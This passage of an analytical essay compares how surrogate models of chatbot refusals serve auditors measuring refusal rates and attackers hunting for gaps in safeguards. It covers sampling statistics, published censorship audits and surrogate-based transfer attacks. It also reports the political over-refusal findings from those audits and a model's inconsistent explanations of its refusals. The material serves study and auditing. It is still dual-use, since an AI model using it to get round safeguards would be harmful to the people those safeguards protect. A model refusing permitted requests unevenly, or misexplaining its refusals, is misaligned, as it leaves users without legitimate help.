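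The theorems show that evasion can take far fewer queries than reconstruction, and that its difficulty depends on how rare the gaps are and how much structure the attacker can exploit. For language models, only experiments can determine these two factors. The theorems don't give the number of queries needed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot.

### How many requests a rate takes

The auditor's problem has a simpler theory, and its main result does not depend on the shape of the boundary at all. Suppose an auditor draws *n* requests at random from some population, sends each one once, and finds that the target refuses a share *p* of them. The standard error of that share has the same form as the one for repeated tries of a single request, with *p* in place of *f*. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains for tests of language models generally, a 95% confidence interval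 extends *z* = 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. To get a margin of ε, the auditor sets

ε = *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and solves for the number of requests:

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/ε².

For a refusal rate of about 20% and a margin of 2 percentage points, *n* = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.02², which is about 1,540. Halving the margin quadruples the number, so a margin of 1 point takes more than 6,000 requests, while a margin of 5 points takes about 250. The formula has no term for the number of features or the complexity of the rule, so an auditor needs about 1,540 requests whether the target refuses according to a list of ten words or billions of learned parameters.

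Comparing two groups takes more data, since both rates are uncertain. Suppose an auditor sends 100 requests about each of two groups and finds refusal rates of 14% and 34%, as in an audit described in the next section. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.14 × 0.86/100 + 0.34 × 0.66/100) = 0.059,

so the gap of 20 points is about 3.4 standard errors. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 8 to 32 points, so the auditor has good evidence that the target treats the groups differently and only a rough idea of how differently. Measuring the gap to within 2 points would take about 3,300 requests per group.

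These calculations assume that the requests are independent, but often they aren't. Auditors often write a few templates and fill in different names, and a target that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error three times as large on one reading test that asks many questions about each passage. If the same were true of the 200 requests above, the gap would shrink from 3.4 standard errors to about 1.1, and the auditor would have no convincing evidence of a difference.

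An auditor can recover some of the precision by sending the same requests about both groups and changing only the group's name, so that some of the variation between requests cancels out. With a correlation of 0.3 between the paired verdicts, the gap in the example would rise to about 4.0 standard errors.

Sending each request several times helps much less. Miller splits the variance of the measured rate into a part from the choice of requests and a part from the model's randomness, and repetition reduces only the second. If a target has a 20% refusal rate and changes its verdict on 4% of requests from one run to the next, randomness accounts for one eighth of the variance, so even unlimited repetition would remove no more than that. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore spend most of it on new requests. Counting repeats as new requests would also make the result look more precise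 than it is. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, is designed to prevent this mistake.

The auditor's harder problem is choosing which population of requests to measure. There is no agreed distribution of requests to sample from, just as attackers have no agreed way to measure the distance between requests. The formula gives the precision of a rate only for the population the auditor sampled. Outsiders rarely have a random sample of what people actually ask a chatbot, so they use public collections or write their own requests. A margin of 2 points then applies only to the set they used, and the rate among real users could be quite different.

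Measuring a rate occasionally takes fewer queries if the auditor reconstructs the model first. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) compares this approach with plain sampling for estimating a gap between two groups. Plain sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries to estimate the gap within a margin of ε, while learning a linear classifier with *d* features takes only about *d* log(1/ε) if the data is well-behaved. With 20 features and a margin of a tenth of a percentage point, that is roughly 140 queries against a million, ignoring constant factors. (The paper also considers audits that stay valid if the company later changes its model, which plain sampling does not guarantee.) But a chatbot's refusals are nothing like a linear rule with 20 features, and few auditors need a margin that small.

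Choosing queries carefully can also give a more accurate estimate than random sampling, without building a full copy of the model. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) estimates only the components of a model that affect the property of interest. On a data set about criminal defendants, the method's average error in measuring a gap between groups was 0.6 points for one simple model, compared with 7.7 points for random sampling. The models tested had a modest number of defined features, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain with free text.

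### What a surrogate's errors do to each

Suppose now that the auditor uses a surrogate's predictions instead of querying the target. Let *d*₁ be the share of requests where the surrogate predicts a refusal but the target answers, and *d*₂ the share where the surrogate predicts an answer but the target refuses. The surrogate's refusal rate differs from the true one by *d*₁ − *d*₂, so the error in either direction is at most *d*₁ + *d*₂, the total share of requests on which the two disagree. A surrogate with 95% agreement therefore gives a refusal rate within 5 percentage points of the true one, and much closer if the two kinds of error nearly cancel. At the 76% accuracy of the 2023 surrogate of ChatGPT, the error could be as large as 24 points.

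An estimate of the gap between two groups is less reliable because the errors can run in opposite directions. With 5% disagreement in each group, the surrogate could overstate one group's rate by 5 points and understate the other's by 5, which shifts the gap by 10. A true gap of 20 points could then appear as anything from 10 to 30. Ajarra and colleagues prove more generally that the error in the gap is at most the overall disagreement divided by the smaller group's share of requests. For two equal groups and 5% disagreement, that is again 10 points. If one group makes up only a tenth of requests, the bound rises to 50 points, because all the surrogate's errors might be in that group.

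These are worst cases, but lopsided errors do occur. Chouldechova and colleagues give a similar example with automated graders, which judge whether a reply was harmful. Two systems each give harmful replies half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%, a false gap of 14 points. A surrogate would create a false gap in the same way if it over-predicted refusals for questions mentioning one religion and under-predicted them for questions mentioning another.

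An auditor can reduce sampling error towards zero by sending more requests to the target. Sending a million requests to the surrogate measures the surrogate very precisely but leaves the possible 10-point error in the gap. To guarantee an estimate of the gap to within 2 points from the surrogate alone, the auditor would need 99% agreement between surrogate and target in each group, which may be more than the target's own randomness allows. Otherwise the auditor has to send a random sample of requests to the target and measure the surrogate's errors directly.

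A surrogate's agreement with the target gives an attacker no comparable guarantee. For example, a target might answer 10 of 10,000 harmful requests, and two surrogates might each agree with it on 99% of the 10,000.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it predicts the target will answer | 110 | 90 |
| Of those, requests the target does answer | 10 | 0 |
| Agreement with the target | 99% | 99% |

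An attacker who tried A's suggestions in random order would find a gap after about 10 attempts on average, compared with about 900 without a surrogate. B's suggestions would all fail. The agreement score cannot distinguish A from B, and a surrogate that predicted a refusal every time would score higher than both, at 99.9%.

The example favors the attacker because it assumes that the requests come from the same set used to measure agreement. Attackers tend to write unusual requests because the target's developer may not have prepared for them, and agreement on ordinary requests does not guarantee agreement on unusual ones. The surrogate might still be right about them, since two models trained on similar text can share blind spots, but such transfer needs separate evidence.

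### Whether needing less means gaining more

People are partly right, but make several mistakes, when they argue that attackers must benefit more from a surrogate because attackers need only one gap, while auditors need to understand the whole boundary.

One gap can be enough, but attackers usually want an answer to a particular question, and a gap on another subject doesn't help them. Lowd and Meek gave the spammer a cost function for this reason. Without one, the problem would be trivial, because any harmless message would get past the filter.

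An auditor can measure an overall refusal rate without mapping the whole boundary. This can be done with 1,540 requests, which is fewer than the median number of queries in any of Lowd and Meek's spam trials, though spam filters and chatbots are too different for a direct comparison. If a share *q* of an attacker's attempts succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/*q* attempts on average. Attackers therefore need fewer requests than auditors, on average, when safeguards let through more than one attempt in 1,540, and they may need far more when safeguards are stricter.

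Even where attackers need less information than auditors, they may not gain more from a surrogate. The benefit of a surrogate is the effort it spares in querying the target directly, minus the effort of building it. If one attempt in 100 works, an attacker needs about 100 attempts without a surrogate, so a surrogate can't spare more than that. In comparison, Reuter and Schulze trained theirs on 10,000 of ChatGPT's replies. An attacker who needs little information also benefits less from a model of the whole boundary, because most of it covers prompts the attacker has no reason to try.

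A surrogate could save an attacker many more queries if gaps were very rare, say one in 100,000 attempts. But then 10,000 training examples, even if they were all attempts of that kind, would most likely contain no gap, so the surrogate would have to infer where the gaps are from ordinary refusals and answers. This might work if the target's mistakes follow a pattern, but its builder couldn't tell from the agreement score whether it had worked. A surrogate is therefore hardest to build and check when an attacker would gain most from it.

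Counting queries leaves out the value of secrecy, since an attacker might accept many more queries in total to send fewer suspicious ones. But the benefit of secrecy is unrelated to how much of the boundary the attacker needs to know.

A full map is more useful to someone with many questions. An auditor who wants to compare refusals across 20 topics, each to within 2 points, could need about 30,000 requests to the target. With a good surrogate, the auditor could make a first pass over all 20, then check the most suspicious results. But the disagreement bound applies separately to each topic, so a surrogate with a good overall score could still be badly wrong about a small topic.

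Most auditors don't need a full map of the refusal boundary, so it may be possible to help them without giving one to anyone. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes that audit queries should reveal as much as possible about the property being audited and as little as possible about the rest of the model. The company would assemble a pool of suitable queries, and the auditor would choose from it. This would make the model harder to copy, but it would also give the company some control over what the auditor can ask.

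A better argument for worrying more about attackers is that a single answer to a dangerous question could do serious harm, while a careful table of refusal rates may change nothing. That could justify restrictions even if surrogates helped auditors more often than attackers. But it counts against surrogates only to the extent that they help attackers get harmful answers they would not have got by asking the target directly.

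### When an auditor looks for rare failures

Some auditors want to know whether a system ever helps with the most dangerous requests, rather than its average failure rate. The sample-size formula offers them little reassurance. Suppose an auditor sends 1,540 such requests and the target refuses them all. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.19%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 1,900 of every million similar requests from users would get an answer. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens once in 100,000 requests, the auditor would need to send about 300,000.

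The same holds for repeated replies to a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some requests produced a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more samples. A test that takes one reply per request would almost always record these requests as safe.

An auditor in this position has the same problem as an attacker and has to search for failures instead of sampling at random. Finding one failure proves that a gap exists, which is enough for some purposes. If a company has promised never to help with a certain weapon, one documented answer shows that it broke the promise, even if its refusal rate is high. A surrogate would help this auditor as it would help an attacker, by indicating where to look, and its agreement score would be just as uninformative for the auditor.

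The auditor's task is harder than the attacker's if the public also wants to know how often such failures happen. A failure found by searching is almost no evidence of how common it is, because the search favoured requests that were likely to fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is impractical. In its experiments on very small models, methods that search through possible inputs often found no failure and returned an estimate of zero. Methods that use the model's internal activations avoided this, but an outsider with black-box access can't see those activations.

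Extrapolation may get round the problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test request is to produce a particular bad behaviour, and finds that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows. From a small test, the method could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many requests. An attacker has no use for the forecast, because it predicts how high the probabilities will get without identifying the requests that produce the behaviour.

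## What audits of refusals have found and what a surrogate adds

Most audits of refusals use no surrogate. The auditor writes requests, sends them to the target and counts the refusals. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports one such audit by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. The Board wanted to know whether AI models are more reluctant to criticise governments that punish criticism. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies on authorities in ten places. Five enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board picked four authorities in each place, including a named leader and the government as a whole, and sent every request five times, which produced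 13,524 usable replies.

When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board's other requests showed no such gap. The models refused to give a yes-or-no opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places. They refused to justify violence or joke about it 94% of the time for the permissive places and 92% for the restrictive ones.

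The gap rests on fewer independent observations than the number of replies suggests. The flyer and limerick requests combine two templates with 40 authorities to make 80 different prompts, and prompts about the same country may well get similar treatment, so it is more cautious to count countries. Four of the five restrictive places had the highest refusal rates, Taiwan came fifth, and the other restrictive place came sixth. If the laws had nothing to do with refusals, the chance of a split at least this lopsided would be 2 in 252. The pattern is therefore probably real for these ten places, but it may be weaker elsewhere because the Board chose the restrictive ones as prominent examples.

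Taiwan is an exception among the permissive places. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5%, compared with 7.5%. Taiwan's laws can't explain the difference. The models may have learned to treat anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive, but the Board acknowledges that an audit of replies can't establish the cause.

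The models' own explanations were also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against the Turkish president, and it wrote in one reply that the rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it made the flyer every time when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles.

### Changes that nobody announced

The Board's audit covers a single month. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. It asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, and records whether they explicitly refuse. The overall refusal rate ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. On topics heavily censored in China, DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages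 and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

AI Watchman also detected two sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's image abroad rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%. The first change came during ceasefire negotiations over Gaza, and the second as Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion pills. The timing is only weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to either event. The numbers of pages are also small. GPT-5 reached 20% on abortion by refusing two pages, each of which AI Watchman had requested once.

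GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose about a week later, and this time Dai and colleagues checked by sending several of the prompts 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat "History of abortion" every time and never refused a control page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although AI Watchman had never recorded a refusal for that page, so one try per round can miss a page that the model refuses most of the time. Nobody had run the same hundred tries before the apparent change, so its size is uncertain. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, are more cautious about both findings, although Metaxa helped to build AI Watchman. They write that refusals about Israel "may have" increased, and that GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion returned to its earlier level after a week.

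Asking a model to recite an encyclopedia page is unusual. In about 70% of its refusals, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text, even though it repeated many longer pages. The 3.9% refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it refuses ordinary questions about these topics. An artificial test is better suited to detecting change, because its unusual features stay the same from one round to the next.

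### Which product the auditor measured

The Board and AI Watchman both used APIs, which are easy to automate, while most people use a website or an app. The Board also switched off the optional filters its cloud providers offered. Its results therefore describe the models more than the complete systems the public uses.

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether models moderate their replies differently through an API than through a website. In October 2025 they put 100 statements on sensitive subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 both ways. A researcher entered the website prompts by hand because the websites would not accept automated ones. The researchers then asked several judges which reply in each pair was more moderated, a term that covers warnings and evasions as well as refusals.

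GPT-4o, one of the judges, picked the website's reply as the more restricted one in 18% of pairs for both products, and the API's reply in 9% of pairs for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. The paper's abstract presents these figures as the share of replies that each route moderated, but they only count pairs in which one reply looked more restricted than the other. They are also weak evidence of a difference between the routes. If both were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur by chance about one time in eight, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 nearly half the time.

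Other judges gave very different results. Two human annotators rated Gemini's website stricter in 6 pairs and its API stricter in 4; for ChatGPT, the counts were 3 and 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated ChatGPT's website stricter in 78 pairs and its API stricter in 5, but its verdicts matched the humans' on only 14% of those pairs. A fourth judge, a small classifier that scored each reply separately, rated Gemini's API replies as moderated more often than its website replies. The study gives auditors a good reason to report whether they used the website or the API, but it doesn't establish how much stricter the websites are.

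Auditors can sometimes tell which layer of a system refused. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security conference, tested five Chinese chatbots on 80 politically sensitive questions. The researchers wrote each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each of the 240 versions five times in March 2025. They could separate blocks by a filter from refusals that the model wrote by examining the data each service sent to their browser. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14.

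In four of the five services, the filter that screened questions blocked the same ones in all five runs. The filters that screened answers were much less consistent. Of the 349 versions they blocked at least once, they blocked only 29 in all five runs. An answer filter reacts to what the model writes, which differs from run to run.

A filter on questions depends only on the request, so a surrogate could in principle learn it almost perfectly. With a filter on answers, even an ideal surrogate could only give the probability of a block. A surrogate would also need examples in every language it is meant to cover. Qwen blocked two of three questions about disputed sovereignty when Ablove and colleagues asked them in English, but usually answered them when they were asked in Chinese.

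Counting refusals also misses replies that leave things out. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures and treated selective omission as a separate form of censorship from outright refusal. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, studied over 700,000 replies from 15 models in 13 languages and found evasive answers in 14.3% of German contexts and 24.9% of Zulu ones. A surrogate trained only on refusals would also miss omissions and evasive answers.

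### What a surrogate could add

All of these auditors had to decide in advance what to ask. The Board could report on Taiwan only because it had put Taiwan on its list. A surrogate runs on the auditor's own computer and costs almost nothing per request, so the auditor can run a million requests from public collections through it and look for topics where the surrogate predicts many refusals. A topic that makes up one request in a thousand would appear about a thousand times in the million, but only once or twice in a random sample of 1,540, too rarely to notice.

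The surrogate can find such a topic only if the requests resemble others that the target refused, so it can't be expected to detect a rule that applies to one topic alone. If the Board had trained a surrogate on its results for the other nine places, the training data would not have shown whether the models treat Taiwan like Japan or like China.

A surrogate can also help describe a disparity. The models refused the Board's flyers more often than its limericks, and requests about some leaders more often than others. With two templates, it is hard to tell how much depends on the country, on a title such as "King", or on the mention of a protest. An auditor can change one of these at a time in thousands of varied requests and see how the surrogate's predictions change. The statistical model the Board used to test its main result works a little like this, since it relates refusals to the legal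 status of each place while controlling for other variables.

Auditors of other systems have used surrogates in this way for years. In 2018 Sarah Tan and colleagues described Distill-and-Compare, a method for auditing risk scores, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained one readable model to imitate the scores and another of the same kind to predict the actual outcomes. If the first model gave a factor more weight than the second did, the scoring system seemed to give it more weight than the outcomes justified.

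An auditor of refusals has no actual outcome to train the second model on, because no later event proves that a system should have refused a request. The auditor could instead train it on people's judgements of which requests the company's written policy forbids. The comparison would then show where the system departs from the policy as those people read it.

Surrogates are less useful for comparing two current versions of a target. Two surrogates that each agree with their own version on 95% of requests could disagree with each other on up to 10%, even if the versions behaved identically. Sending both versions the same requests, as AI Watchman does, is usually better.

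A surrogate becomes more valuable once a company has withdrawn the older version of its model. Metaxa and Engler point out that researchers cannot find out later how a model would have answered a question nobody asked it. An auditor who had kept a surrogate could at least estimate whether the old version would have refused. Nobody could check that estimate, so it could raise suspicion about how the old version behaved but would hardly be enough to support an accusation.

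### How surrogates did where the answer was known

It is easiest to judge whether a surrogate helps auditors when someone already knows what the audit should find. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, tried this with two systems that score text. One was a hate-speech detector they had deliberately trained to be less accurate on comments about Black people. The other was GPT-4.1 mini, which read short biographies and estimated how likely each person was to be a professor. Neither system was used to refuse requests, so the results apply to refusals only by analogy.

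The auditor had to measure the gap in accuracy between two groups, where accuracy is the chance that the system scores a random positive example, such as a toxic comment, higher than a random negative one. For the hate-speech detector, the gap was about 14 percentage points. An ordinary surrogate of the detector often got the direction of the gap right early on, but needed roughly 500 to 750 queries to get the size right. A small audit would have used much of its query allowance by then, so Hartmann and colleagues decided not to use a surrogate's scores in place of the target's.

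They used surrogates to choose the queries instead. After each round, their method finds the surrogates with the largest and smallest gaps among those that fit all the replies so far. The true gap should lie between these two. The method then queries the texts on which the two surrogates differ most, since the replies should rule out many of the remaining possibilities.

On the hate-speech detector, the average error fell below 2 points after 144 queries. Sampling that only kept the groups in proportion needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. On GPT-4.1 mini, the first method needed 340 queries and proportional sampling needed 1,748, about five times as many.

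The factor of 41 is quite uncertain. The 95% interval for the ordinary method runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries, so the saving could be closer to ninefold. With a looser margin of 5 points, the saving shrank to less than sixfold for the detector and about 1.4-fold for GPT-4.1 mini. The method also takes several hours on a powerful graphics processor for each audit. Queries usually cost very little when auditing refusals, so an auditor might prefer to pay for the extra ones.

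In a second test, the auditor had to find faults it had not been told about. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited all 32 models three times each. It had access only to their predictions and was not told which models had flaws.

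In each audit, GPT-6 Astra wrote an equation as a surrogate for the audited model. These surrogates had an average *R*² of 0.976, meaning they accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of altered models. All three misses were in audits of the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects.

The success came with many false or trivial alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,089 problems that Liu and Yang could check, and 60% of those reports failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to matter much. About 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find. GPT-6 Astra reported more problems in the unaltered models than in the flawed ones, with an average of 17 per audit against 10. The order of its list helped, because when it found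 the planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first.

These results are encouraging for auditors, but refusals would be harder to audit. Each stroke model had 25 defined inputs and returned a precise number, which carries far more information than a yes or no. The prompt listed three kinds of problem for GPT-6 Astra to look for, and a conventional program written to find those kinds caught all 24 flaws. The surrogates' contribution is also unclear, because GPT-6 Astra could query the models directly and might have found the flaws without writing an equation.

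### Correcting a surrogate with a few real requests

Auditors can get a trustworthy refusal rate from an imperfect surrogate by measuring its errors and subtracting them. Survey statisticians have long used this idea under the name of the difference estimator. The auditor first applies the surrogate to a large pool of *N* requests and averages its predictions. The auditor then draws a smaller random sample of *n* requests from the same population, sends them to the target, and works out how far off the surrogate was on average. Let *y* be 1 if the target refuses a request and 0 if it answers. The corrected estimate is

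*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *f̂*(*x*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *f̂*(*x*)),

where the first sum runs over the pool and the second over the sample.

Suppose the surrogate predicts refusals for 17% of a pool of 100,000 requests. The auditor sends 480 other requests to the target. The target refuses 18 that the surrogate predicted it would answer, and answers 6 that the surrogate predicted it would refuse. The surrogate's rate is therefore too low by (18 − 6)/480, or 2.5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 19.5%.

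This estimate is right on average however bad the surrogate is, as long as the sample is random and the auditor didn't use it to train the surrogate. If the surrogate predicts too few refusals, the first term is too low, but the second term makes up the difference on average. A bad surrogate does make the estimate less precise.

The method saves queries because the surrogate's errors vary less than the refusals do. In plain sampling, the variance for each request is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for a 20% refusal rate. With the correction, the pool is so large that almost all the uncertainty comes from *y* − *f̂*(*x*), which is zero whenever the surrogate is right. If the surrogate is wrong on 5% of requests, equally often in each direction, the variance is 0.05, so the auditor needs a little under a third of the queries. For a margin of 2 points, that means about 480 requests to the target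 instead of 1,540.

The same method works for comparing two groups, with a separate correction for each. If disagreement is 5% in both groups, measuring the gap between refusal rates of 14% and 34% to within 2 points would take about 960 requests per group instead of 3,300.

The saving depends on the refusal rate and on the surrogate's agreement with the target. An auditor can improve on the basic method by giving the surrogate less weight when it is less reliable. With the best weight, the share of queries needed is 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the surrogate's verdicts and the target's. The table assumes the two kinds of error are equally common.

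| Refusal rate | Agreement | Queries needed, as a share of plain sampling | Share with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 31% | 29% |
| 20% | 90% | 63% | 53% |
| 31% | 76% | 112% | 81% |
| 2.5% | 98% | 82% | 65% |

The third row uses the refusal rate and accuracy of Reuter and Schulze's 2023 surrogate of ChatGPT. With that surrogate, the basic correction would have taken more queries than using no surrogate. The fourth row uses a refusal rate like those in AI Watchman. When refusals are that rare, even 98% agreement saves fairly few queries, because a surrogate that always predicted that the model would answer would already agree with it 97.5% of the time.

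The target's randomness limits the saving further. In the earlier example, where randomness made up an eighth of the variance, the auditor would still need at least an eighth of the queries even with a perfect surrogate.

Training a surrogate also takes queries. Reuter and Schulze's surrogate needed 10,000 replies, and the correction saves about 1,060 queries for each rate measured to within 2 points, so an auditor would have to measure about ten rates to make up for the training. An auditor who wants a single refusal rate would therefore use fewer queries without the surrogate. One who wants rates for 20 topics could need about 9,600 queries for the corrections and 10,000 for training, compared with about 31,000 for plain sampling. This assumes that the surrogate reaches 95% agreement on every topic, which is optimistic. An auditor who already has thousands of replies from earlier work would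 save more.

The correction also works with stand-ins other than a trained surrogate. An auditor could send many requests through the API, where automation is easy, use the results to predict what the website would refuse, and correct the estimate with prompts typed into the website by hand. If the API and the website agreed on 95% of requests, the auditor would have to type about 480 prompts instead of 1,540 to get a refusal rate for the website, which is the product most people use.

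### When the copy looks fairer than the original

A surrogate can agree closely with an unfair target and still look fair, because its errors can run in opposite directions for two groups. If the target refuses 25% of requests about one religion and 15% of similar requests about another, a surrogate with 95% agreement in each group could refuse 20% of the requests in both.

Someone could build a misleading surrogate on purpose, which Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues called fairwashing in 2019. They showed that one can search for a simple model that closely imitates an unfair one but looks much fairer, then present it as an explanation of the unfair model. The danger is greatest when a company supplies the surrogate for its own model, since it can choose a flattering one from the many that fit about equally well. Outsiders should give little weight to such a surrogate, even if its agreement score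 is high.

An auditor can hide a fault by accident, because a simple surrogate leaves out whatever its form can't express. Liu and Yang compared GPT-6 Astra's surrogates with equations of a standard form that an analyst might choose. The standard equations couldn't reproduce an abrupt jump in risk, or an error confined to patients with a particular combination of symptoms. Most of the 32 models had a planted flaw, and many of the flaws were of these kinds. The standard equations still reached an average *R*² of 0.959, so anyone who relied on that score would have thought the equations described the models well.

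Companies can also reasonably object that findings from a surrogate are about someone else's model. Suppose a target refuses 3% of everyday requests, and a surrogate agrees with it on 98% of them, wrongly predicting refusal as often as it wrongly predicts compliance. A third of the refusals it predicts will be wrong, and a report that listed all the predicted refusals as the company's would contain many false accusations.

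An auditor can answer the company by confirming each finding on the target before publishing it. This usually takes few requests. Suppose a surrogate predicts that the target refuses 14% of requests about one group and 34% about another. With about 70 independent requests to the target on each group, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large at the usual 5% significance level. If the gap shows up, it no longer matters that the auditor first found it with a surrogate. The company can still dispute the choice of requests or the definition of a refusal, but it could do that with any audit.

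The requests used for confirmation have to be new. An auditor who checks 421 topics at the 5% level should expect about 21 false alarms if nothing is wrong, and the topics that look worst will include many of them. Repeating the analysis on the same replies would produce the same false alarms. A fresh sample removes most of them, although the auditor should still use a stricter threshold if many topics reach the second stage.

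Confirmation works less well against fairwashing, because it catches false alarms but not gaps that the surrogate hides. If the surrogate shows no gap, the auditor has no reason to check. The corrected estimate solves this problem for gaps that the auditor has thought of. In the example of the two religions, a random sample of 480 requests per group would show that the surrogate's rate was about 5 points too low for one and 5 points too high for the other. Correcting for these errors would reveal the 10-point gap, with a margin of about 3 points. The auditor's best protection against a gap that nobody has thought of is to look for patterns in the sampled requests on which the surrogate and the target disagreed. All of this assumes that the target treats an auditor's requests like anyone else's, but a company may be able to make it treat them differently.

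## What a surrogate adds to an attack

An auditor has to correct for a surrogate's errors, but an attacker can simply try a harmful request and see whether the target answers. The argument that surrogates help attackers has four premises:

1. An attacker can build a good enough surrogate from the target's replies.
2. Weaknesses found in the surrogate transfer to the target.
3. Work on the surrogate replaces queries to the target.
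4. The saved queries matter to the attacker.

The argument needs all four. Without transfer, for example, even a surrogate that needs very few resources only produces prompts that the target refuses. The evidence is uneven. A surrogate in the strict sense predicts refusals, but most studies of attacks on chatbots use a stand-in, which is a complete chatbot that writes its own answers. Only some stand-ins were trained on the target's answers.

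### How good a copy has to be

An attacker may be able to use a copy that would be too inaccurate for an auditor. The evidence comes from image classifiers, where an attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) made two copies of a handwritten-digit classifier hosted on MetaMind, a commercial service. The original classified about 95% of digits correctly, and the copies 81% and 67%. Images altered to fool the copies also fooled the original up to 84% and 79% of the time, respectively. In a test with traffic signs, images made with the least accurate of three copies fooled the original at least as often as images made with the other two. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a copy's accuracy was not strongly correlated with how often its altered images fooled the original.

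This makes the first premise easier to satisfy than one would expect from the accuracy figures for surrogates. Yao and colleagues' surrogates, which sorted unfamiliar prompts with 80% to 87% accuracy, might be good enough for an attacker, but the attacker would have to test the surrogates' suggestions on the target to find out.

Chatbots present another difficulty, because a stand-in can learn a target's answers without learning its refusals. Jahan and Sun's unsafe copy of a medical model, for example, was given no information about when the original refused. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested 32 open models, also reports that distillation may systematically weaken safeguards. A stand-in with weak safeguards is poor practice for an attacker, because if it would have answered a harmful request even without an attack, its answer doesn't show how to get the target to comply.

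### Transfer from images to chatbots

The early results on images made transfer look easy. Papernot and colleagues needed about 6,400 queries for the digit classifier. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), used 800 queries and made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabel 96% and 89% of altered inputs, respectively.

Transfer did much worse on harder tasks. In the digit experiments, any wrong label counted as a success. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) used ordinary photographs and required a particular wrong label. Transfer alone worked 3.4% of the time, while attacks that could also query the target worked nearly every time. Attacking a chatbot resembles both cases. A guard classifier has only two verdicts, so any mistake on a harmful request lets the request through, but the attacker also needs the model to write one particular answer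 that is complete and correct.

Commercial image services were also harder to fool than laboratory models. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested 180 combinations of surrogate model, training data and attack on services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. The attacks transferred poorly on average, although some combinations worked fairly consistently. Several patterns from laboratory studies did not hold, including the rule that attacks transfer better from simpler surrogates.

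Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that people have exaggerated the threat because an attacker can't predict which attempts will transfer, and failed attempts may harm the attacker. This objection is weaker when the transfer rate is higher. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts, a rate of 3.4% gives a 29% chance of at least one success, while a rate of 45% makes success almost certain.

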